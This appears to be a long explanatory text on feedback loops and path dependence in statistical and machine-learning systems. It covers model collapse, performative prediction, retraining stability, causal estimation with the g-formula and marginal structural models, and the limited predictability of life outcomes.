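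Early luck has almost no effect on the final ability gap. Starting the tracker 20 points too high or too low for everyone changed the gap only to 3.1 or 4.4 points, because the starting value stops affecting the tracker's estimates within a few dozen exercises. The gap comes from a bias that recurs at every grading, like the small bias Laufer added to each risk assessment, and anyone who knew the error rate could forecast the gap.

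Kamalov and colleagues propose occasionally giving a slightly harder exercise to students whose estimates lag behind the class, and raising the estimate if they pass. This cut the ability gap to 0.3 points. It also raised the other students' final ability from 92 to 97.5. Much of the benefit therefore came from correcting the tracker's general lag.

Keeping a longer record of marks would not have exposed the bias. On exercises of equal difficulty, a student who answers 52.6 percent correctly under the biased grader produces the same pattern of marks as one who answers 50 percent correctly under a fair grader. Having a person regrade a sample of the answers is the surest way to tell the two cases apart.

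## Models retrained on data their own decisions produced

Kamalov and colleagues' records were perfectly graded, but companies often retrain a model on data that include text earlier versions wrote or the results of decisions those versions informed. The history then accumulates in the model, so an error in one version can affect everyone whom later versions assess.

### Learning an average from its own outputs

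Suppose a model estimates the average number of days people take to repay a small debt. Its first estimate is the average of n real cases. It then generates n artificial cases scattered around this estimate, and its developer retrains it on them. The variance of individual cases, σ², is known and fixed, so only the estimate of the average can be wrong.

The average of n independent cases has variance σ²/n, so the first estimate misses the truth by a random error with that variance. If each new batch replaces the last, every round adds another independent error with the same variance. After t rounds, the variance of the estimate is:

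t × σ²/n

If each new batch instead joins the earlier ones, it makes up only 1/t of the data at round t. The older batches average to the previous estimate, and the new one averages to the previous estimate plus a fresh error. The estimate therefore moves by 1/t of that error, and its variance after t rounds is:

σ²/n × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The steps shrink so quickly that the estimate settles at a fixed value, but that value is random.

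The table shows the typical error in days for batches of 100 cases with a standard deviation of 10 days. It also includes a rule under which each batch replaces the last but contains one real case in every hundred. That case moves the estimate 1 percent of the way back to the truth each round, so the variance levels off at σ²/n divided by 1 − 0.99², about 50 times its first value.

| What happens to old data | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 | Round 1,000 | Does the first error fade? |
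|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced | 1.0 | 3.2 | 10.0 | 31.6 | No |
| Replaced, with 1% real cases | 1.0 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 7.1 | Yes |
| Kept | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | No |

Keeping the data makes the process path-dependent, because the first batch's error never leaves the estimate. If the cases were yes-or-no outcomes that arrived one at a time, this would be a Pólya urn. The rule with 1 percent real cases is ergodic, and the first error halves every 69 rounds. But later errors are larger, so in the long run its estimates are more than five times as far off as those from keeping the data.

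### Whether this amounts to model collapse

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as a decline in generative models as developers train each generation on more AI output. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues, who brought the problem to wide attention, showed that indiscriminate training on model output makes rare events vanish and irreversibly narrows a model's behaviour. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes their experiment with the language model OPT-125m and the three sources of error they identified: finite samples, models that cannot represent the real distribution, and imperfect training. Only the error from finite samples occurs in the repayment example.

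That example also holds the variance of the outputs constant. If the model has to estimate the variance from each batch too, and each batch replaces the last, the variance shrinks toward zero. With batches of 100, a typical run keeps 36 percent of its variance after 100 rounds and 0.6 percent after 500. The average variance over many runs doesn't change, because a few runs with very high variance offset the rest. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging a single run instead of this average, since developers of large language models carry out only one training run. A song's average rank in Music Lab similarly didn't show how the song would rank in a single run.

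Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that developers need not throw data away. They proved, for particular models, that the error stays at most π²/6 times its original level if developers keep the real data in the training pool along with every generation's output. *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) reports this proof and extends the bound to a large family of standard statistical models, of which the repayment example is about the simplest.

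Part of the disagreement is over definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than the same amount of real data would give. By that standard, even the model that keeps its data collapses, because after 100 rounds it has 10,000 cases but 163 times the variance that 10,000 real cases would give. The same model does not collapse if the term means that errors grow without limit.

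*Position* (2025) considers a model with a fixed list of possible outputs, retrained repeatedly on batches of its own outputs, each replacing the last. An output missing from one batch can never return, so eventually only one is left. The expected number of retrainings this takes is proportional to the batch size. For two equally common outputs, it is about 1.4 times the batch size, or 1.4 million retrainings with batches of a million. *Position* concludes that, taken at face value, this poses virtually no present threat. But rare outputs disappear much sooner. One that appears once per batch on average has a 37 percent chance of being lost at the next retraining.

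By 2026, researchers broadly agreed that discarding real data is dangerous, but not on how much real data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable for normal distributions when synthetic data replace real data completely, and argues that even 1 percent real data makes a qualitative difference. The table supports this, though an error seven times the original may still be too large. *Context Collapse* also cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, and a reply arguing that many catastrophic scenarios assume unrealistic training conditions. Both could be right, because the error caused by a fixed share of biased data may be tiny even though more data of the same mix cannot remove it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding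 that stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data retained and how the training set grows.

Evidence about released models is limited. *Dream machine* (2026), a work on the creative economy, describes the evidence as mixed as of mid-2026 and adds that most companies have not disclosed how much synthetic text they filter out. Outsiders therefore can't tell which row of the table best describes a commercial model.

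### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A prediction usually affects later data through people's reactions, whereas generated text can enter the training data directly. Prediction is called performative when deploying the model changes the data it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. A site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service that predicts a road will be empty sends drivers there, and the road fills with traffic.

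The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast published with enough authority would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. Similarly, suppose a candidate's supporters grow complacent when polls look good, so that the candidate's actual share of the vote is 70 percent minus 0.4 times the forecast share. A forecast of 70 percent produces a result of 42 percent. If the pollster corrects the forecast to 42 percent, the result is about 53 percent.

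In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can allow for the forecast's own effect. In this election, a forecast of 50 percent produces a result of 50 percent. They proved that at least one forecast comes true whenever the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. On a graph of the outcome against the forecast, both between 0 and 1, the curve starts on or above the same diagonal used for the urn function and ends on or below it. Unless the curve jumps, it has to meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

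The proof gives no method for finding an accurate forecast if nobody knows the curve, and more than one forecast may be accurate. If voters responded according to the S-shaped curve of the majority-of-three urn, forecasts of 0, 50 and 100 percent would all come true. The pollster could not use accuracy to choose among them, and the choice would decide the election.

### An accurate forecast can do harm

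In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt brought these ideas into machine learning and defined two goals. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss (a measure of error) on the data that the first model's use produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

Suppose a probation office uses one forecast, p, for everyone's chance of missing an appointment, and supervises people more closely when p is higher. The supervision makes missed appointments more common, so the actual rate is 0.2 + 0.5p. A forecast of 40 percent comes true, and it is stable. Its average squared error can be worked out for any p:

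(0.2 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.8 − 0.5p)p² = 0.2 + 0.1p

The error is 0.24 at the stable forecast, p = 0.4, and 0.20 at p = 0. The optimal forecast is therefore zero, although one person in five still misses an appointment. The stable forecast exactly matches the resulting rate of missed appointments, but that rate is twice as high as it is under a forecast of zero.

An audit of the office's own data would find nothing wrong with the 40 percent forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that an evaluator can check stability with one model's data, but checking optimality requires knowing how every other model would perform once deployed.

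Perdomo (2025) shows in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always find accurate forecasts efficiently, even when a small change in the forecast makes outcomes jump. The forecaster repeatedly issues forecasts, observes the outcomes and adjusts the forecasting rule, using an algorithm that stays calibrated whatever the outcomes are. For each new person, the forecaster then picks one of the past rules at random. These forecasts match outcomes on average, both overall and within groups chosen in advance, and the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The result assumes that forecasts affect only people's outcomes, not the characteristics used to make the forecasts.

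Perdomo's own example shows that forecasts can be accurate in this sense and still have a large error. If the forecast is 50 percent or less, the outcome is one percentage point more likely than forecast, and if it is higher, one point less likely. No single forecast matches the probability it produces, but switching at random between 50 percent and slightly above it is right on average. The squared error is then about 0.25, practically the worst possible in this example. Always forecasting 0 percent, or always 100 percent, is off by one point but has a squared error of only 0.01.

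So Morgenstern was wrong that public forecasts must fail, at least if success means calibration. But the example shows that a forecast can minimise error and still lead to a bad outcome. If the outcome is leaving school without a diploma, a forecast of 0 percent leads to 1 percent of students dropping out and a forecast of 100 percent leads to 99 percent, yet the two are equally accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call changing the data to reduce error "steering" and distinguish it from learning. Whether steering helps people depends on whether the loss measures anything besides error.

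A warning may be useful only if it leads people to prevent what it predicts. School counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. If the help works, more of those students graduate than the model predicted. Retraining the model on these results would raise the predictions for similar students, and some could then land above the cutoff and lose the help that led others like them to graduate.

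### When retraining forgets its start

The 2020 work also covers whether ordinary retraining reaches a stable model. If the probation office replaces its forecast each year with the rate it just observed, the forecasts follow the same formula as the chances in the two-state chain, so they approach 40 percent from any starting point. Each round multiplies the forecast's distance from 40 percent by 0.5, the slope of the response. If the slope were −1.5, each forecast would overshoot the stable value by more than the last.

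The general theorem has three conditions. The data must change by at most ε for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The gradient of the loss (its rate of change with respect to the parameters) must change by at most β for each unit of change in the data. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most that factor. For squared error in the one-number example, β/γ is 1, so the factor is ε, which is the size of the slope.

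Under these conditions, which exclude strong feedback and cutoffs, the first model has no lasting effect. With a cutoff, retraining may never settle. Suppose the outcome is 1 when the forecast is at most one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome then makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1, and no stable forecast exists.

The basic framework also has no memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, people respond to each model as if it were the first. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj introduced a stateful version in 2022, in which today's data depend on earlier deployments:

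Dₜ = (1 − α)Dₜ₋₁ + αD(θₜ)

Here Dₜ is the data distribution at round t, θₜ is the current model, and D(θₜ) is the distribution that the model would eventually produce. Once a model is replaced, its influence on the data decays exponentially, as old gains do in Kumar and Yeoh's discounted totals. The process is Markov if the state includes the latest distribution and the current model.

### Guarantees without assumptions about people

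In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) removed the assumptions about how people respond. Their result concerns no-regret algorithms, which update a model after each observation. Over many rounds, such an algorithm's average loss approaches or falls below that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. This holds even if an opponent picks each observation after seeing the current model, which includes the case where people react to the model.

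Farina and Perdomo prove that choosing at random among all the models the algorithm has produced is approximately stable, and that the approximation improves with more rounds. Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest, is a no-regret algorithm for losses such as the squared error in the cutoff example. Starting from 0 in that example, its forecasts are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, which approach one half. Keeping old data prevents wild swings in the forecasts, as it does in the repayment example, but the outcomes continue to alternate between 1 and 0.

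The theorem extends to stateful settings in which the data can depend in any way on all earlier models. But it only guarantees how well a model does in hindsight. Suppose a website recommends one of two songs to each visitor, with probabilities equal to their shares of past plays, and everyone plays the recommended song. If each song starts with one play, this is a Pólya urn. A model that forecasts the next play from the past share satisfies the guarantee in every run. After 1,000 plays, its average squared error is at most about 0.01 above that of the best fixed forecast in hindsight, but the theorem can't be used to predict where the share will settle.

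The guarantee also does not compare the data that arose with the data a different model would have produced. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that a stable solution can be the worst possible one, and leave open which conditions would make stable solutions optimal.

Putting each new model into use also takes substantial resources. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large social media platform might manage only a few dozen deployments a year. They reduced the number needed to roughly d × log(1/δ), where d is the number of parameters and δ is the permitted departure from stability. As δ shrinks, this is exponentially fewer than previously required, but a model with thousands of parameters could still need thousands of deployments. They also show that the models in a suitable mixture can be averaged into one stable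 model if the 2020 conditions hold, including the borderline case where εβ/γ equals 1. For stronger feedback, Anagnostides and colleagues have shown that finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable.

The world may also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) treats the data as a mixture of people's responses to the model and outside influences. A larger outside share lets retraining tolerate stronger feedback. If that share is always at least half, the permitted ε doubles. But outside changes also move the stable model, and retraining has to follow it. Retraining does this well if the stable model moves slowly and badly if it jumps about, and the theory does not predict the jumps.

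### Which signal retraining settles on

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) asks what a model eventually learns when it strongly influences the data it is retrained on. In his main example, a site predicts how long visitors will watch each video and promotes videos with high predicted watch times. Average watch time is the sum of a stable signal, such as the video's quality, and a feedback term proportional to the prediction.

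Suppose a video's watch time in minutes is its quality plus three times the site's prediction. A good video has quality 2 and a poor one has quality 1, but the site starts by predicting 1 minute for the good video and 5 for the poor one. With ordinary retraining, both predictions grow without limit and the poor video always stays ahead. Hardt adds regularisation, a penalty on large predictions. If the penalty divides each new prediction by five, the good video's prediction stays at 1 minute while the poor one's falls to 3.2, 2.1, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.85. Whatever the first predictions were, they approach 1 and 0.5, the same 2-to-1 ratio as the videos' quality.

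At these limits, visitors watch the good video for 5 minutes and the poor one for 2.5, still five times as long as predicted in both cases. Retraining recovers the relative sizes of the stable signal's values, which Hardt calls its direction, but not their absolute size. Relative sizes are enough for a ranking, but not for a lender who needs to know the actual chance of default.

For rankings, Hardt also considers rescaling the predictions to the same overall size after every round. This works however strong the positive feedback is, as long as the stable signal is not zero and the first predictions do not point in exactly the opposite direction to it, but convergence slows as the feedback gets stronger. If clicks are 90 percent due to display and 10 percent due to quality, his measure of misalignment shrinks by at least a tenth per round.

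These results depend on feedback being equally strong for every item. If the feedback is 1 for the good video and 4 for the poor one, the same penalty gives final predictions of 0.5 and 1, which puts the poor video first. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences, and he notes that the result may then not follow the stable signal. The stable signal may also be something other than quality. If police record offences more readily in one neighbourhood regardless of the forecast, that bias is a stable signal, and retraining will preserve it.

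Hardt can estimate the strength of the feedback from three successive models. The poor video's prediction changed by −1.8 and then by −1.08, a ratio of 0.6, and multiplying that ratio by five gives the true feedback of 3. In the earlier cases, undisturbed score histories were not enough to detect feedback. Here each retraining works like an experiment because it changes the predictions while quality stays the same. The method fails if quality or the feedback drifts over time. Hardt also uses the estimate to calculate the model that would be stable without a penalty. With feedback of 3, that model predicts −1 minute for the good video and −0.5 for the poor one. Negative times are impossible, and these predictions rank the poor video above the good one.

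He applies the same reasoning to language models. If 10 percent of each training set is fresh, high-quality data and the rest comes from the latest model, the initial error halves about every 6.6 rounds. The error still disappears eventually if the fresh share shrinks slowly, as in 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which shrink faster, half of the initial error remains permanently.

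If the developer keeps all earlier data and a tenth of each addition is fresh, the error after t rounds shrinks only in proportion to t^−0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. Hardt's analysis assumes unlimited samples and so leaves out the random errors that accumulate in the repayment example, which explains the apparent conflict with the case for keeping data. Keeping data protects whatever was in the first pool, which is useful if that data was good but harmful if it was biased.

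### Making a feedback loop ergodic

A stable model can still treat two similar people differently for life because they started differently. *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with control theory, the study of systems that adjust in response to feedback, as a thermostat does. In the paper's model, an AI system issues decisions, people respond partly at random, a filter summarises their responses, and the system retrains on the summary. Equal treatment concerns one pass through this loop, while equal impact requires each person's average outcome over many passes to approach a limit that is the same for everyone and doesn't depend on starting conditions.

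Their conditions, which resemble those of the Ergodic Theorem, concern a graph of the loop's possible states, with arrows for the possible moves. If the arrows lead from every state to every other, directly or through other states, a stationary distribution exists. If the loop can also get from any state to any other in the same fixed number of steps, which rules out rigid cycles, it approaches that distribution from any start. The proof for linear systems also requires the controller and the filter to be stable, so that the effects of their starting values fade.

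Some common controllers fail this last test. A controller with integral action responds to the sum of all past errors, without discounting older ones. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Fioravanti and colleagues showing that such controllers can destroy ergodicity even if they regulate the group as a whole. Suppose a controller must keep 50 of 100 households in a scheme and observes only the total. It meets the target whether the same 50 take part every year or the other 50 do. Since there is no error to correct, whichever arrangement arises first can persist.

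Ergodicity is necessary but not sufficient for equal impact. Two people's long-run average outcomes can differ even if neither average depends on where that person started, as with two-state Markov chains that have different yearly transition probabilities. The conditions also don't show how long the averages take to settle.

Zhou and colleagues use credit to illustrate the conflict between their two goals. If a lender offers $50,000 to everyone without a default, people with low incomes default more often and eventually lose access to credit. Limits of three times salary treat people differently but may let them repay and build a good history. To test the idea, they ran five simulations of 1,000 American households from 2002 to 2020, with mortgages of 3.5 times income. Every household received a loan in the first two years. After that, lending depended on a scorecard, retrained each year,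 that used the household's past default rate and whether its income exceeded $15,000. The average default rates of Black, White and Asian households fell towards a similar level.

The simulation is weak evidence that real lending would behave the same way. It draws a new income for each household every year from the distribution for its race, so no household stays poor and being refused a loan never lowers a household's later income. The simulation therefore leaves out most of the lasting differences that could keep households' averages apart.

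Their example scorecard may also violate their own condition. It subtracts 8.17 times the default rate, adds 5.77 for an income above $15,000, and approves scores above 0.4. A household that defaulted in both opening years has a default rate of 1, so even with an income above $15,000 it scores −2.4 and the lender refuses it. The default rate counts only years in which the household had a loan, so it stays at 1, and the household is permanently excluded unless retraining makes the scorecard more lenient.

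## Estimating and forecasting effects over a lifetime

The retraining examples assumed that someone knew how people respond to each decision. A probation office has to estimate those responses from its records. Regression, the usual method, gives wrong estimates when an early decision changes a circumstance that influences the next one. Random assignment to strict or lenient judges avoids this problem for a single decision, but later decisions are rarely randomized.

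### Why regression fails for a sequence of decisions

In this example, a probation office assigns 500 people to strict supervision and 500 to ordinary supervision by coin toss. Strict supervision involves appointments during working hours, so 60 percent of people under it lose their jobs, compared with 20 percent of the others. At a second assessment, the office orders strict supervision for 80 percent of the people who lost their jobs and 20 percent of those who kept them. The chance of a later arrest is 10 percent, plus 30 percentage points if the person lost their job and 10 points if their second supervision is strict. The table shows the expected numbers.

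| First supervision | Job | Second supervision | People | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Lost | Strict | 240 | 120 |
| Strict | Lost | Ordinary | 60 | 24 |
| Strict | Kept | Strict | 40 | 8 |
| Strict | Kept | Ordinary | 160 | 16 |
| Ordinary | Lost | Strict | 80 | 40 |
| Ordinary | Lost | Ordinary | 20 | 8 |
| Ordinary | Kept | Strict | 80 | 16 |
| Ordinary | Kept | Ordinary | 320 | 32 |

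The office wants to know how much the arrest rate would rise if it supervised everyone strictly both times instead of never. Under the rules, the rate would be 38 percent (0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1) with strict supervision both times and 16 percent (0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2) without strict supervision. Of the 22 percentage point difference, 12 points come from extra job losses and 10 from the second round of supervision.

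An analyst who has only the table might overstate the effect of strict supervision by comparing the 280 people who had it twice with the 340 who never had it. Their arrest rates are 46 and 12 percent, but part of this 34-point gap is due to job loss. The office chose people for the second round partly because they had lost their jobs, which also makes arrest more likely. Job loss is therefore a confounder, a factor that influences both a decision and the outcome.

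The standard remedy is a regression that adjusts for job loss by comparing people with the same job outcome. Among people who lost their jobs and then had strict supervision, half are later arrested whichever kind of supervision they had first. The regression therefore estimates a total effect of 10 points, all from the second decision, and omits the 12 points that the first decision caused through job loss.

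The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) calls this pattern treatment-confounder feedback. Leaving job loss out of the regression exaggerates the effect, and including it removes part of the effect.

Adjusting for job loss can also cause what *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes as collider bias. Suppose half of the people in each group drink heavily, which the file doesn't record. Under strict supervision, 80 percent of drinkers and 40 percent of the others lose their jobs. Under ordinary supervision, 40 percent of drinkers and none of the others do. Among people who lost their jobs, then, everyone under ordinary supervision is a drinker, compared with two-thirds of those under strict supervision. If drinking also raises the chance of arrest by 30 points, strict supervision will seem to reduce arrests among people who lost their jobs. The regression's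 total falls to 4 points, while the true effect is still 22. *Chapter 20: Treatment-Confounder Feedback*, a set of course notes, warns that such an estimate can even have the wrong sign.

### The g-formula

The epidemiologist James Robins's g-formula avoids both errors by following events in order. For strict supervision both times, the calculation has three steps:

1. Find how many people lose their jobs after strict first supervision, which is 60 percent.
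2. Find the arrest rates among people who had strict supervision both times. They are 50 percent for those who lost their jobs and 20 percent for those who kept them.
3. Average those rates using the shares from step 1, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38.

For ordinary supervision both times, the same steps give 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16, so the formula recovers the 22 points. If a and b are the two decisions and l is the job outcome, the general formula is:

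P(arrest under a and b) = Σ P(arrest | a, l, b) × P(l | a)

The sum runs over both job outcomes. The regression holds job loss fixed, but the formula lets it change with the first decision. The formula also gives 22 points when some people drink, because drinking affects the office's second decision only through job loss.

With more assessments, the analyst repeats these steps for each one. Ten yes-or-no decisions and ten job outcomes make more than a million possible histories, most of which will not appear in the data. Analysts therefore fit a statistical model to each step and use the models to simulate people's histories.

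### Marginal structural models

*Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) introduced a method that weights people instead. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the probability of the decision they received, given their history. Among people who had strict supervision both times, the 240 who lost their jobs had an 80 percent chance of the second order, so each has a weight of 1.25 and together they stand for 300 people. The 40 who kept their jobs had a 20 percent chance, so each has a weight of 5 and together they stand for 200.

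In this weighted group of 500, job loss is again 60 percent, the same as among everyone who started under strict supervision. Weighted arrests are 120 × 1.25 + 8 × 5 = 190, or 38 percent. The people who never had strict supervision also count as 500 after weighting, with 8 × 5 + 32 × 1.25 = 80 arrests, or 16 percent. The first decision needs no weight because everyone had the same chance of starting under strict supervision.

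A marginal structural model is an equation for the average outcome under each sequence of decisions, which the analyst fits to the weighted data. With a and b equal to 1 for strict supervision and 0 for ordinary, the equation here is:

Arrest rate = 0.16 + 0.12a + 0.10b

A medical example in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* has the same structure. The HIV drug zidovudine affects patients' counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and those counts predict both later treatment and survival. Without adjustment, patients on the drug died at 3.6 times the rate of those not on it. Adjusting for their health at the start reduced the ratio to 2.3. A marginal structural model gave a ratio of 0.7 (95 percent confidence interval 0.6 to 1.0), so the drug probably lowered the death rate.

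### What both methods assume

Both methods assume that the record includes everything that influenced both a decision and later arrests. If officers also reacted to hostility they never wrote down, both estimates would be biased. People with each relevant history must also have some chance of receiving each decision. If the office always ordered strict supervision after job loss, the records would include no one who lost a job and was then left alone. And "strict supervision" has to mean the same thing in the records as in the policy under study.

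The g-formula also needs accurate models of job loss and arrest, while weighting needs an accurate model of how the office decides and the right equation for the average outcome. Because the two methods can fail for different reasons, an analyst can use one to check the other.

Automation makes the first assumption easier to satisfy and the second harder. If a score alone determines the decision, the score's inputs are all on file. But a fixed cutoff gives the same decision to everyone with the same file, so researchers can't compare similar people who received different decisions unless officials sometimes override the cutoff.

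Long sequences also make the weights unstable. Someone who kept their job through ten assessments but received a strict order at every one, each with a probability of 20 percent, would have a weight of 5¹⁰, or almost ten million. The estimate could then depend on a few unusual people.

Studying path dependence often means estimating the effect of one early decision when later decisions follow as usual. Because the first coin toss was random, comparing the two groups is enough to estimate this effect. The 500 people who started under strict supervision had 168 arrests and the others had 96, a difference of 14.4 percentage points. Job loss accounts for 12 of those points, and the greater chance of a second strict order accounts for the other 2.4.

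### Forecasting one person's life

An office could know all of these effects exactly and still forecast individuals badly. Researchers often measure accuracy by R², the proportion by which a forecast reduces the average squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. R² is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than predicting the average. In the supervision example, a forecaster who knew every rule, each person's job outcome and both decisions would have an R² of only 0.17.

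Matthew Salganik, one of the designers of Music Lab, helped organise a large test of such forecasts, the Fragile Families Challenge. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams used 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams saw outcomes at age 15 for half the families and had to predict them for the rest. The six outcomes were the child's school grades and grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship and eviction, and whether the main caregiver had been laid off or taken part in job training.

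The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only 11 percent. The best entries did only somewhat better than a regression with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something similar. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

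According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes*, 6 percent of the families in the training data had been evicted and 21 percent had experienced a layoff, and R² values are hard to compare when outcomes differ so much in frequency. For eviction, an R² of 0.05 would mean that, if the forecasts were calibrated, evicted families had an average predicted risk of 10.7 percent and the others 5.7 percent. A city could use that difference to decide where to offer help, but it could not confidently predict which families would be evicted.

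### Why the predictions missed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the forecasts of grades had failed. They divided the average squared error into two parts:

Prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variation among people whose recorded features are identical. A model has learning error when its estimate of the average for such a group is wrong. If children with one set of features average 3.0 on the grade scale, a model that predicts 2.8 for them has a learning error. A model with no learning error would still predict 3.0 for a child in that group who got 2.0.

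The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error. Some events happened after the last survey, as when the father of a girl called Bella died and her mother became depressed. The survey never covered other influences, such as the elderly neighbour who got Lola ready for school each morning. Some questions were too coarse. Hennessey gave the lowest available answer, "not very close", about her mother, who sometimes threw her out of the house. The best model predicted a grade average of 2.71 for her, but she got 1.25.

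These stories were told after the fact, so they can't establish that Bella's grades fell because her father died. To reduce one source of bias, the researchers had someone who didn't know the child's grades lead each interview. They chose many children whose grades the model had predicted badly, so the interviews don't measure how common each source of error is.

More data may not solve the problem. Records on more families reduce learning error but not irreducible error. More variables can reduce irreducible error, but they also give the model more combinations of values to learn. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be far more combinations than people who have ever lived.

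### More outcomes, more people and newer models

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, checked whether the Challenge had happened to pick six hard outcomes. They predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median improvement over a regression with one variable was 0.01.

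A few outcomes were much more predictable, including whether the child's biological parents were married to each other (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Two variables, sex and height percentile at age nine, predicted height nearly as well as the best models. Cantrell and colleagues used half the sample, 2,121 families, so larger datasets might give better results.

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition that tested that possibility. In it, 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey with 987 known outcomes for training. Others used government registers covering about six million people and trained their models on the outcomes of about four million.

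The competition scored forecasts by F1, which combines the share of new parents that a model identifies with the share of its predicted parents who have a child, and has a maximum of 1. The best register model identified 64 percent of the new parents, and 55 percent of the people it selected had a child, which gives an F1 of 0.59. The best survey model scored 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises F1, but the survey model also had a lower squared error when both models made predictions for the same people. It had a great advantage because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. A model with only that answer scored 0.64.

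The register model's accuracy hardly improved once it had trained on about 100,000 people, so sample size was not the main limit. To estimate how much chance limits accuracy, Sivak and colleagues simulated conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure for people whose age, partnership and intentions were known. The best possible F1 for the survey was 0.94 if contraceptive failure caused 1 percent of births and 0.86 if it caused 17 percent. The best survey model scored well below both, so better data or methods could still improve predictions.

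Language models have not yet overcome these limits. In the Dutch competition, a large language model fine-tuned on written life histories scored 0.57, just below the winning decision-tree model. A transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) trained on coded life events got the same score. It was a version of life2vec, which its developers first trained on Danish records. Christina Silcox, a health researcher, told Scientific American that she would not quit her job based on life2vec's forecasts of individual deaths.

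The register entries closed in October 2024, so they say nothing about the strongest models of 2026. Later work has mostly shown that the approach is workable:

- Satish, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, fine-tuned a model called Cruijff on text summaries of six million Dutch lives. It predicted births better than a simple demographic benchmark, and it improved when the summaries included a decision-tree model's predictions.
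- *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) found useful information about who would move house, and larger transformers gave fewer false alarms.
- Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, trained a language model with 24 billion parameters on survey histories. They suggest that older methods may be inaccurate because they discard the order of events.

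New kinds of data may help more than new models. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, a source that most surveys and registers lack.

The LifeSentence paper also proposes using the model to explore how a life might have gone differently, but life histories observed without intervention can't on their own establish what an early event caused.

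### What low accuracy implies about path dependence

Low forecast accuracy does not show that early chance events have lasting effects. In the two-state chain, which is not path-dependent, a forecast six years ahead based on the first score has an R² of about 0.0002. The R² is much higher, at 0.28, when forecasting any later draw from the first ten in the Pólya urn, which is path-dependent.

Low accuracy does not rule out lasting effects either, because a decision can do serious harm on average while explaining little of the variation between people. In the supervision example, the first coin toss raises the arrest rate from 19.2 to 33.6 percent, but a forecast based on the toss alone has an R² of only 0.027.

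The case of Charles, another child in the interviews, shows that an unpredictable outcome can be temporary. His predicted grade average was 3.15, but he reported 1.75 for a term when he attended online school from the basement and often played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs, and his grades recovered. A survey taken a year later might have found nothing unusual. Bella, however, dropped out of high school, so her father's death may have had a lasting effect. The model mispredicted both children's grades, and no one could tell from its errors which setback was temporary.

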